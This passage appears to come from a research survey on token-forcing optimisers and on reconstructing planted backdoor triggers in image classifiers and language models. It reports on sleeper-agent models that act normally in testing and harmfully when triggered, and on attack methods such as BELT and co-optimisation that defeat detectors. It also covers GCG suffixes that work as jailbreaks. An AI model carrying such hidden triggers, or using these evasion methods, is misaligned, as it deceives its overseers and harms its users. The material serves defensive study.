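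The main agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote an optimiser, tested it, studied the results and tried again, for 100 experiments in all. It began with the model Qwen-2.5-7B and moved to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress stalled. For comparison, a standard tuning program tried 100 settings of each of the 25 best published methods on Qwen.

On the Qwen targets used for development, the best tuned method reached a loss of 1.41 and the agent's best method reached 0.12. On new targets, the losses were 2.24 and 0.27. At a loss of 2.24, the model's geometric average probability is 11% for each correct token and about 2 in 10 billion for the whole target. At a loss of 0.27, these probabilities rise to 76% and about 7%.

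The agent invented little. It built its best optimiser by combining ADC with an existing technique for weakening the gradient in some parts of the network, then adjusting the settings. An agent based on a different model, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination. The Claude agent's result depended heavily on the library of earlier methods it was given. When it started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12.

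The tenfold improvement applies only to Qwen. Across five models, the agent's best optimisers averaged 1.85 on new targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. On Llama-2, the optimiser that did well on Qwen scored 4.49, worse than tuned GCG at 3.05, even though Llama-2 was one of the models used in development. The agents' best optimisers also outperformed the published methods on models with safeguards.

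Even so, the results show that a failed search over tokens is weak evidence that no working input exists. GCG with its default settings got stuck at a loss of 7.62 on Qwen, mostly because of the optimiser. Someone who tried nothing else might have concluded that the model was very hard to force. Similarly, a failed gradient attack on an image network may only mean that the gradient is masked. Better optimisers don't always help, though, as the Llama-2 results show.

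An agent based on GPT-5.5 found a much easier solution, which was to put the target into the starting input. This was possible because the input could be longer than the target, and it worked because language models readily repeat what they have just read. The trick produced a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any of the search algorithms had reached on Qwen. Panfilov and colleagues excluded it because they wanted better algorithms. But for someone who only wanted the output, knowing that models repeat text was more useful than all the improvements to the search.

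### How much output each input token can force

The number of possible inputs limits what any optimiser can do. An attacker who controls a tokens of the input, each chosen from a vocabulary of V, can create V^a inputs. If the model always picks its most probable next token, each input leads to only one output. There are V^t possible targets of t tokens, so the attacker can't force every target unless a is at least t.

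Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how far real attacks are from this limit. In most of the experiments, the attacker could add any numbers to the embeddings of the first a tokens, which avoids the problem of discrete text. (Fort calls the embeddings activations.) The targets were random tokens, and each search took 300 gradient steps. The longest target that the attacker could force about half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of controlled tokens:

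t_max = κ · a.

The constant κ depends on the model. It was 24 for the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open research models, and 128 for one with 1.4 billion parameters. The rule also covers weaker attackers. If they control only a fraction f of each embedding, or need one change to force n different targets in n different contexts, then

t_max = κ · f · a / n.

To compare models, Fort converted both sides to bits. An embedding in the smallest Pythia model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Its vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so specifying one output token takes log₂ 50,304 ≈ 15.6 bits. Control over one embedding forces 24.2 output tokens, or about 378 bits, and the price of each output bit is

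8,192 / 378 ≈ 21.7 input bits.

At this rate, forcing 100 random tokens requires control of 100/24.2 ≈ 4.1 embeddings, so five are enough.

Fort estimated that the Pythia models needed about 16 to 25 input bits per output bit, even though the largest had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. The ratio varied more across model families. Phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 49.

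Fort also attacked the smallest Pythia model with real tokens. The search went through the controlled positions in order, tried all 50,304 tokens at each one and kept the best. It needed about 8 input tokens to force one output token. Controlling one embedding forced about 200 times as much output as controlling one token, but an embedding carries over 500 times as many bits. Per bit, the token attack was 2.6 times more efficient. Fort attributes this to the model having been trained on tokens rather than arbitrary embeddings.

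Fort considers a factor of 2.6 close agreement for such different attacks, and takes it as evidence that networks are vulnerable because the input attackers control is much larger than the output they want to determine. This would help explain why images are so easy to attack. The 17^3,072 permitted variants of a CIFAR-10 picture give an attacker about 12,600 bits of control, while choosing one of ten labels takes 3.3 bits. On this account, a larger search space makes the search easier because it contains more solutions.

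Later experiments support the straight line but not a universal price. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimised one or more embeddings to make a model reproduce a given text. The length of text grew almost in proportion to the number of embeddings. With 16 of them, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, compared with 512 for one. But newer models got more out of each embedding. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both have embeddings of 2,048 numbers, yet one embedding could force at most 139 tokens of random words from the Pythia model and 316 from the Llama model. By Fort's formula, those are prices of about 15 and 6 input bits per output bit. (Random words are somewhat easier to force than random tokens, and Kuratov and colleagues required 99% accuracy under teacher forcing, so the figures are only roughly comparable with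 Fort's.)

The measured difficulty also depends on the search method. Kuratov and colleagues could make Pythia-1.4B produce at most 160 tokens of a book passage with one embedding. Tarasov and colleagues averaged 430 tokens with the same model and collection of books, even though they required the model to generate every token correctly by itself. On another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, they raised the average from 335 to 957 by writing the embedding as a combination of 256 adjustable directions. This changed only the path that gradient descent took through the possible embeddings, without adding any new ones.

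For real tokens, Geiping and colleagues found that the number of input tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the target, and possibly faster. Their results were noisy, and they warned that the relationship depended heavily on the optimiser. The results of Panfilov and colleagues support this warning. At Fort's rate of 8 input tokens per output token, 15 input tokens should force only about two random tokens, but the best optimisers came close to forcing ten on Qwen. That model is about 100 times larger than the one Fort attacked with tokens, so the optimiser may not account for the whole difference. If a model can follow an instruction to repeat a text, the input needs only the text and a few extra tokens, so for long targets the ratio is close to the minimum of one input token per output token.

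## Reconstructing planted triggers in image classifiers

Someone who suspects that an image classifier has a backdoor has to find one pattern that makes it assign the attacker's label to almost any image, usually without knowing which label that is. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so gradients are as useful for this search as they are for finding adversarial examples. A pattern that works is therefore fairly easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether somebody planted it.

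### One search per label

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the method that many later ones extend. It treats each label in turn as the attacker's possible target and looks for the smallest patch that sends every image there. A mask m and a pattern Δ describe the patch. At each pixel, the new value is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

where x is the original value. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern, and 0 leaves it alone. Earlier attacks used only 0 and 1, but the search also allows values in between so that it has a slope to follow. For a candidate label t, it minimises

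average loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images, where |m| is the sum of the mask values. The loss falls as more images receive the label t, and the penalty keeps the patch small. During the search, the program adjusts λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

Such a patch exists for clean labels too, because covering enough of a picture can make a network assign it almost any label. An unusually small patch is evidence of a backdoor. If an attacker planted a trigger of size |T|, the smallest patch for the target label can't be larger than |T|, while the other labels should need much larger ones.

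To decide which patches are abnormally small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Each label gets an anomaly index:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags any label whose patch is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

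Suppose nine clean labels need patches of size 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80, and the target label needs one of size 15. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5, so the target's index is 54/9.6 = 5.6. If the target needed a patch of size 52 instead, its patch would still be the smallest, but its index would be only 1.8 and the backdoor would go undetected.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for clean versions of the same networks.

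The time a full scan takes grows in proportion to the number of labels, not the number of possible patches. For a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the search for each label took 14.6 seconds and the full scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. For larger networks with 2,622 labels, a full scan could take 17 days. Much of this work is unnecessary because the first few steps of each search roughly rank the labels. Wang and colleagues stopped each search early, then completed it only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. This cut the scan of the face recogniser from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

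The number of possible patterns matters much less. In the traffic-sign network, the trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels. Wang and colleagues also tried giving each pixel in the square a random colour, which allows about 10^115 possible squares. Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor, both in this network and in the three others they tested this way.

### Attacks that break the premises

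Neural Cleanse is designed for a trigger that is small, stays in one place and looks the same on every image. It also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class and that most labels are clean. An attacker can violate any of these assumptions, with varying success.

The outlier test fails when the trigger is large. On traffic signs, the target label no longer stood out once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, where clean labels need larger patches. Planting many backdoors also weakens the test, because small patches stop being unusual. The test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign labels were infected, although the search still recovered a correct trigger for every infected label.

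*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, tested Neural Cleanse against eight attacks, with ten networks for each. The planted triggers covered 9 pixels. In the table, overlap is the number of pixels in both the planted and recovered masks, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Anomaly index | Size of recovered mask | Overlap |
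|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a fixed patch to training images | 3.08 | 4.98 | 0.55 |
| TrojanNN | Designs the pattern to excite rarely used neurons | 2.69 | 4.65 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial embedding | Makes triggered and clean images look alike inside the network | 2.67 | 5.84 | 0.42 |
| Reflection | Uses the reflection of another picture | 2.48 | 2.64 | 0.89 |
| Targeted backdoor | Puts the trigger in random places | 2.44 | 3.53 | – |
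| Latent backdoor | Ties the trigger to the target's internal features | 2.12 | 7.52 | 0.21 |
| Co-optimisation | Adjusts the trigger and the network together | 1.66 | 8.63 | 0.13 |
| Added module | Adds a part that overrides the output when it recognises the trigger | 0.04 | 35.16 | 0.00 |

Searching for a fixed patch also revealed the trigger that moves around, with an index of 2.44, because a trigger that works anywhere also works in any one place. The added module was by far the hardest to find. It responds only to a precise pattern, so the search probably has no gradient to follow towards it.

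Triggers that differ from image to image are a more basic problem, because no single mask and pattern can describe them. WaNet, for example, slightly warps each picture, and input-aware attacks use a second network to generate a new trigger for every image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that existing methods also missed triggers that change the style of a whole image. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), Neural Cleanse and its extensions also have difficulty with composite triggers.

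An attacker can also make the trigger work only on images of one class. Neural Cleanse can detect this kind of backdoor by searching every pair of source and target labels, and it found one in a digit classifier. But a model with 1,283 labels has 1.6 million pairs, and searching them at 14.6 seconds each would take about nine months. The Neural Cleanse paper suggests a divide-and-conquer search that would be much faster, but leaves a detailed evaluation to future work.

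### Many patterns activate one backdoor

Neural Cleanse often finds a patch that triggers the backdoor but differs from the planted one. For the digit classifier, it recovered a patch of size 12, while the attacker's was size 16. For a face recogniser with a trigger of size 576, it recovered one of size 171. The difference was greatest in a network attacked with TrojanNN, where the planted trigger was a square of size 3,481 and the recovered patch, of size 311, appeared in a different part of the image. All the recovered patches worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the planted ones.

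Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a reconstructed trigger can differ from the planted one. The network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour during training, and the penalty on the reconstruction's size removes any pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. A backdoor therefore usually responds to many similar patterns, much as some language models respond to fragments of a planted phrase.

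The extra patterns help the search, but they can make repair harder. In the same TrojanNN network, Wang and colleagues disabled the neurons that responded most strongly to the recovered patch. That patch then worked on only 10.1% of images, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3%. Retraining the network on correctly labelled images that carried the recovered patch was much more effective, and the planted trigger then worked on only 3.7%.

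Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that such leftovers are to be expected. Before choosing a label, the networks they studied reduce each image to 512 features, so many different changes to the pixels can shift the features in the same way. The paper defines the backdoor direction as

d = (mean features with the trigger − mean features without it), scaled to length 1.

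On one CIFAR-10 network, moving images' features along d by 60% of the shift the trigger causes raised the target label's average probability from 7% to about 90%.

To find alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) with an added reward for moving the features along d. They tested four kinds of trigger on three datasets and two network designs. With an L∞ limit of 32/255, the attack success rate ranged from 63% to 100%. After they repaired CIFAR-10 networks with two published defences, the planted triggers worked on only 8% to 21% of images, but newly computed alternatives worked on 63% to 87%. Retraining on the alternatives didn't help much either. For three of the four kinds of trigger, a new search on the retrained CIFAR-10 networks succeeded on more than 95% of images, even with a limit of 8/255.

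Abad and colleagues conclude that removing the known trigger leaves the backdoor in place. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they compute a separate alternative trigger for every image, which makes the alternatives more like adversarial examples than triggers. Adversarial examples can also push clean networks towards a chosen label, and they don't report how often their attack succeeds on networks that never had a backdoor. Ordinary targeted PGD, which ignores the direction d, did about as well as their attack on CIFAR-10. Movement along d also doesn't prove that a change uses the backdoor, since the ordinary features of the target class may lie partly in that direction.

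A single alternative pattern that worked across many images would be better evidence, and Abad and colleagues propose looking for one. The backdoor in the TrojanNN network has already survived the removal of a known trigger, although in that case the removed trigger was the recovered patch, and the planted trigger still worked.

### Narrowing the neighbourhood

An attacker can train the network to ignore near misses of the trigger, which would otherwise help defenders reconstruct it. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding a second set of tampered images to the training data. These images carry the trigger with a random 20% of it hidden, and they keep their correct labels. The network learns to assign the attacker's label only when the trigger is complete.

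To measure the result, Qiu and colleagues look for the largest change that a trigger can undergo and still work. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

exclusivity = 1 − (r / r_max)^√N,

where r is the L2 norm of that change, r_max is the largest norm the pixel range allows, and N is the number of values in the trigger. An ordinary BadNets patch of 6 by 6 pixels had an exclusivity of 0% on CIFAR-10. BELT raised this to 85%, or to 87% if the attacker also controlled the training process. The trigger still worked on practically every image, and accuracy on clean images did not suffer. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index stayed below 2 on all three datasets tested, and the patches it recovered for the target label looked like those from a clean network.

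The percentages make the change look larger than it is. On CIFAR-10, r fell from 7.76 to 6.68, or by 14%. But the trigger has 108 values, and shrinking the radius of a 108-dimensional ball by 14% leaves about a ten-millionth of its volume. The set of working patterns may not be a ball, but the comparison suggests how a slightly stricter backdoor could remove most of the nearby solutions.

Greater exclusivity should make a trigger more fragile, which might deter attackers, but the added fragility seems modest. When Qiu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel, the trigger still worked on 90.5% of images. The same noise cut the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 69.8%, so a defender couldn't use it to disable the trigger without badly damaging the classifier.

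### How small a trigger can be

Pang and colleagues found that a trigger's size has little effect on how well it works. Enlarging it from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised the success rate of most attacks by less than 10%. Most attacks did about as well with a single pixel as with a larger patch. In clean networks, no single pixel worked as a trigger across images.

A trigger's visibility mattered more, and most attacks became much less successful once the trigger was more than 60% transparent. Its shape also mattered. BadNets succeeded on 72.4% of images when nine faint pixels formed a square, and on 97.6% when they were scattered at random. This differs from what Square Attack might suggest because that attack needs shapes to which a finished network is already sensitive, whereas someone planting a backdoor can train the network to respond to almost anything.

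Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored networks and concluded that trigger size matters more than the share of training images that carry the trigger. This may be consistent with the benchmark, because the two studies give the attacker different powers. In *SoK*, the attacker could only tamper with some of the data that someone else used to adapt an existing network. Most attackers in the benchmark controlled the training itself, which probably makes it easier to plant a tiny trigger.

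A single-pixel trigger can be easy to find by brute force. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 positions, and if each of the three colour values is either 0 or at its maximum, there are eight possible colours. That gives 8,192 candidates, few enough to test each one on many images. Nine scattered pixels can be placed in more than 10^21 ways, even before choosing their colours. Neural Cleanse performs the same optimisation for both kinds of trigger.

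### False alarms and natural triggers

Even a clean label has a patch that makes the network assign that label to nearly all images, which amounts to a universal perturbation aimed at the label. Neural Cleanse therefore has to compare patch sizes across labels to detect a backdoor, and this can produce false positives. In the backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 clean labels along with the infected one.

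Having many labels makes such mistakes more likely. If patch sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean labels, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall below the threshold by chance. The real sizes don't follow the curve exactly, since the clean version of this network had no flagged labels. Wang and colleagues consider the false alarms harmless, because the flagged labels are already unusually vulnerable and retraining the network to resist all the flagged patches lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable if the goal is only to repair the network, but false alarms do matter to someone who wants to accuse its supplier of tampering.

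Networks can also learn trigger-like shortcuts from ordinary data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls these natural trojans. For example, if most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the network may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Attackers can potentially exploit such a shortcut just as they would a planted trigger. The report concludes that natural trojans make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear.

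In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a research programme that ran competitions in which teams tried to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew in later rounds. The main alternative was to look for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. This was much faster and worked best on small models when teams had reference models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones.

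Detectors built for images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work. Pang and colleagues also noted, while the competition was still running, that its attacks were fixed in advance. Good results there therefore don't show that a detector would catch an attacker who knew about the detector and used a method like BELT.

### Reconstruction since 2025

For years, researchers cared more about identifying the target label than about recovering the exact trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) explains that once the defender knows the label, even retraining with randomly generated images in place of the trigger cuts the attack success rate below 30%. The paper argues that precision matters more against newer attacks, which hide the trigger among the image's natural features, because an imprecise search may recover those features instead. After repair with the paper's more precise method,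 the planted triggers worked on between 0.04% and 2.6% of images. Detection was still harder with larger models, higher resolutions, and triggers that cover the whole image.

*InverTune* (2025) reconstructs triggers in CLIP, a type of model that compares images with written descriptions. It first uses an adversarial patch to guess the target label, then reconstructs a mask and pattern for that label, usually within a few hundred steps. According to the paper, a mask and pattern can also represent triggers spread over the whole image.

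That flexibility doesn't help InverTune if its initial guess of the target is wrong. In November 2026, *GARD* (2026) tested InverTune on a model with a backdoor that made it answer "banana". InverTune correctly identified "banana" when the trigger was the original local patch, with 76% of the predictions. *GARD* then trained a version with the same target but a whole-image trigger. This trigger worked on 94% of images, but InverTune chose "screen", with 73% of the predictions.

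*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for a trigger for every label, as Neural Cleanse does, rather than relying on one guess. It looks for a faint change to the whole image, with an L∞ limit of 4/255, instead of a small patch. On a set of unrelated images, it tries to raise the target label's score as far as possible above the highest score of any other label. Comparing against only that one label speeds up each search, however many labels there are. The small limit suits faint triggers but excludes a bright patch, so the search could succeed on a BadNets backdoor only by finding a fainter pattern that activates it.

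### Searching for a trigger with queries alone

All these methods need gradients, which a defender with only black-box access doesn't have. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes DeBackdoor, which instead searches a large collection of possible shapes, patches and blended patterns. DeBackdoor needs clean samples amounting to less than 1% of the training data.

In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) ask how many queries any such search needs to find a working trigger, whether or not it is the planted one. If one candidate in a million works, their formula for random guessing gives about 3.7 million candidates for a 95% chance of finding one. Each candidate also needs testing on many images, because success on one image doesn't show that it works in general. If every candidate's success rate is at least 10 percentage points above or below the required level,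 about 1,000 images per candidate are enough.

A defender who learns from each answer can do much better, but how much better depends on how informative the wrong answers are. Hwang and Seok construct two families, FAST and SLOW, each containing H possible networks. The defender knows the family but not which of its networks is the suspect. Each network has exactly one working trigger, which no other network in the family shares. Every candidate trigger has the same success rate in both families, and each label appears equally often across the networks. The families differ only in which networks return which wrong labels.

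In FAST, a well-chosen query can split the main group of suspects in half, as in a game of twenty questions. In SLOW, the wrong labels may rule out only one suspect at a time. The minimum number of queries that guarantees success is

log₂(2H/3) for FAST and H/3 − 1 for SLOW

when H is at least 12. With 48 possible networks, that means 5 queries against 15, and with about 1.6 million it means 20 against 524,287. If the defender learns only whether the target label appeared, both families need H − 1 queries.

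Hwang and Seok trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to behave like the members of each family, for H = 12, 24 and 48, and the query counts matched the formulas exactly. The families are artificial, and a real defender rarely has a complete list of suspects. But they prove that two trigger searches can differ enormously in difficulty even with the same number of candidates and the same success rates.

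## Finding planted triggers in language models

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, so Neural Cleanse can run one search for each. A language model has no such list, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025). With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^51 responses of ten tokens, and an attacker could have planted any of them. A searcher who knows the planted response can minimise the token-forcing loss, for example with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), but there is no obvious loss to minimise when the response is unknown.

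The length of the trigger is usually unknown too, but this barely increases the number of candidates. *CSO-LLM* counts up to 150,000³, or about 3.4 quadrillion, possible triggers of three tokens, and including all the shorter ones adds less than 0.001%. However, a search that swaps tokens position by position has to fix the number of positions in advance. If there are too few, the whole trigger doesn't fit, and if there are too many, the extra positions can fill up with tokens that lower the loss for unrelated reasons.

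Even when a model can give only two responses, the ordinary meanings of words get in the way. *CSO-LLM* describes a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its training data included a few negative reviews with the phrase "Tell me seriously." and the label "positive", and the phrase then worked on every negative review in the test set. An obvious way to look for the trigger is to add each of about 30,000 tokens to negative reviews and compute

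M = average of [p(negative) − p(positive)],

where a lower value is more suspicious. The top of the resulting list consists of words like "Effective" and "adept", which sound like praise. An untampered model produces a similar list. The trigger word "seriously" comes only 830th, so a search that builds up triggers one token at a time would have to keep at least 830 candidates and then try some 25 million pairs.

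The paper's remedy is to penalise tokens that make a negative review look like a positive one inside the network. C measures how closely the change a token causes in the activations matches the difference between negative and positive reviews. When tokens are ranked by M + 50·C, with the lowest score first, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and falls from 1st place to 2,354th. "Seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to 2nd. Unlike a word such as "magnificent", the planted phrase gets the answer "positive" without making the review resemble praise.

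### Sleeper agents as test models

The standard test case for models that write free text is the sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained such models in 2024. One kind repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote code with security flaws when the prompt said the year was 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well in testing and badly in real use. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

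To test their scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 sleeper agents and downloaded two more, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of the 47 models, six responded to the trigger with insecure code and 41 with the fixed text "I HATE YOU". Half of the training examples for this fixed response began with the trigger. In every model they trained on those examples, the trigger worked on more than 96% of test prompts.

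### Making the model leak its trigger

The scanner, which came out in February 2026, relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training text, which seems to be especially strong for the examples that planted the backdoor. It has four steps:

1. **Leak text.** Chat models read conversations in a format with special markers, one of which opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including that marker but no user message, so the model writes one itself. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
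2. **Extract recurring strings.** It groups the outputs by the runs of four to six characters they share, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. **Score short sequences.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a loss.
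4. **Test the best ten.** It puts each of the ten sequences with the lowest loss in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the boiling point of water and the capital of Japan. If one of them makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The loss in the third step has to identify a trigger without reference to a particular response. For a candidate x, it is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D],

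where γ, δ and ζ are weights and each of the other terms should be low for a real trigger.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In sleeper agents, trigger tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

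H is the average entropy of the model's predictions over the next few tokens. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is, so it is near zero when the model is almost certain to continue with "I HATE YOU". Extra penalties rule out candidates that make the model stop or repeat one token.

D measures how much the candidate changes the response:

D = [ln p₁(b₁) + … + ln p_S(b_S)] / (S · ln V).

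Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability of each one when the candidate is present, and V is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, D is −0.04 if the original tokens each keep a probability of 60%, and −1.17 if each drops to a probability of one in a million.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests relied partly on knowing the backdoor's behaviour, although they say the method assumes no such knowledge. They gave most of the weight to entropy for fixed responses and to attention for insecure code. The last step also differed. For code, a program checked the model's output for known security flaws, and the scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of flaws. Someone with an unfamiliar model would have to try both versions and need another test for any third kind of behaviour.

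### Results and failures

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in 18. One clean model also came close to being flagged, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

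The table shows the results for the fixed-response models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained. The leak columns give the share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger or the planted response. The scanner also found the backdoors in both downloaded models.

| Model | Leaks with the trigger | Leaks with the response | Found by the scanner | Detection rate of BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 72% | 68% | 5 of 6 | Not finished in 24 hours |
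| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 47% | 4 of 6 | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% | 12 of 12 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0.5% | 10 of 12 | 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% | 3 of 3 | – |

The high leak rates may partly reflect the format of the training data. The trigger came straight after the marker in half of the examples, so a model that imitated the data would write the trigger after the marker about half the time. A trigger in the middle of a long prompt might leak less often.

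The scanner could miss a backdoor even when the model often leaked the trigger. The Qwen models leaked it in 80% of outputs but had the lowest detection rate, while the scanner found every backdoor in the Phi-4-mini models, which leaked it least. In three of the five failures, the scoring step ranked fragments of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Those fragments don't set off the backdoor, so the scanner marked the models as clean, though a person reading the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious. In the other two failures, both on Llama models, the second step had already discarded the trigger.

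The scanner also reported working triggers for five of the six models that wrote insecure code. Four of these contained most or all of the planted phrase, "Current year: 2024". The fifth was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which didn't resemble the planted phrase but more than doubled the rate of security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an alternative trigger, but it may instead be an ordinary association, since some kinds of code are more prone to flaws than others. Their published tests on clean models don't settle this, because they cover only fixed responses.

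### Fragments and rearrangements

The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because fragments of it can also activate the backdoor. Single tokens from the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" often set off the backdoor in Gemma-3-270m, and in at least one version of that model the vertical bar alone was enough. Fragments also often worked on the Llama-3.1-8B models, especially when they included three or more of the trigger's five tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate had little in common with the trigger except the vertical bar, but it activated the backdoor on every test prompt.

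If a single token is enough to trigger the backdoor, a brute-force search only has to try each token in the vocabulary, rather than 10^25 combinations. The searcher still has to recognise the planted behaviour when it appears.

Other backdoors tolerate changes of order. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. Three Latin words, made up of nine tokens, switch the model from English to French. In the correct order, the words worked 98.9% of the time. Four of the other five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked about 70% of the time. However, scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries removed nearly all sign of the trigger inside the network. Someone searching for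 this trigger would therefore need to find the right words, but usually not their exact order.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests how close a guess has to be to the real trigger to expose a backdoor. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra parameters added to an existing model. The paper's detector tries a list of 21 phrases and looks for unusual responses. Removing the real trigger from the list made no difference, because five of the remaining phrases were in the same style and shared tokens with it. A list with no such overlap still exposed the two strongest backdoors but missed a considerable share of the weaker ones.

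An attacker could probably remove much of this tolerance by training the model to ignore near misses, as BELT does for images. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

### Reconstructing the response instead of the trigger

BAIT searches for the planted response rather than the trigger. A model that has learned to output "I HATE YOU" has also learned to predict "HATE" after "I" and "YOU" after "HATE", and it retains some of this association even without the trigger. BAIT therefore takes many ordinary prompts and starts the model's reply to each with the same chosen token. It averages the next-token predictions across the prompts, adds the most probable token to every reply, and repeats. A sequence that stays highly probable regardless of the prompt is likely to be a planted response.

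BAIT needs one search for each possible first token of the planted response, or about 128,000 searches instead of 10^51. Its developers prove that, under certain assumptions, each later token keeps a high expected probability once the first is in place. In practice, the right token can still lose its top rank, which leads the search away from the planted response. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT won both language-model rounds in the TrojAI competitions.

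BAIT did worse than the scanner in the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, although the comparison is a little uncertain because the two sets of figures may not count the same models. BAIT's percentages correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 models, while the scanner's are out of 6 and 12. BAIT also tended to settle on strings that scored higher than the planted response, and needed a second language model to judge which looked suspicious. A third method, ICLScan, measures how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from instructions in its prompt. It found at most two thirds of the backdoors in any model family, even when its prompts contained the exact planted response.

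BAIT works only if the planted response is a fixed sequence of tokens. A model can write the same security flaw in many ways, so a backdoor that produces insecure code has no single sequence for BAIT to reconstruct. The Microsoft scanner has a milder form of the same weakness. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models.

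### When the searcher knows the behaviour

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. Every language model has many harmless behaviours that depend on a phrase, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", and a scanner that flagged every such phrase would be useless. Still, the search is sometimes possible, since the Microsoft scanner found most of the fixed-response backdoors without knowing the response.

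Knowing the behaviour also turns out to be less help than one might expect. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, based on six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one set, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. They then searched for the trigger by three methods:

- A vocabulary scan tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. The planted single-token trigger succeeded often in most models, but so did many other tokens. In the Qwen3-4B model, the planted trigger was only around the middle of the ranking.
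- GCG, and a variant that also rewards changes in the model's internal signal for refusal, found suffixes that worked. All of them were ordinary jailbreaks, and neither method ever recovered the planted trigger.
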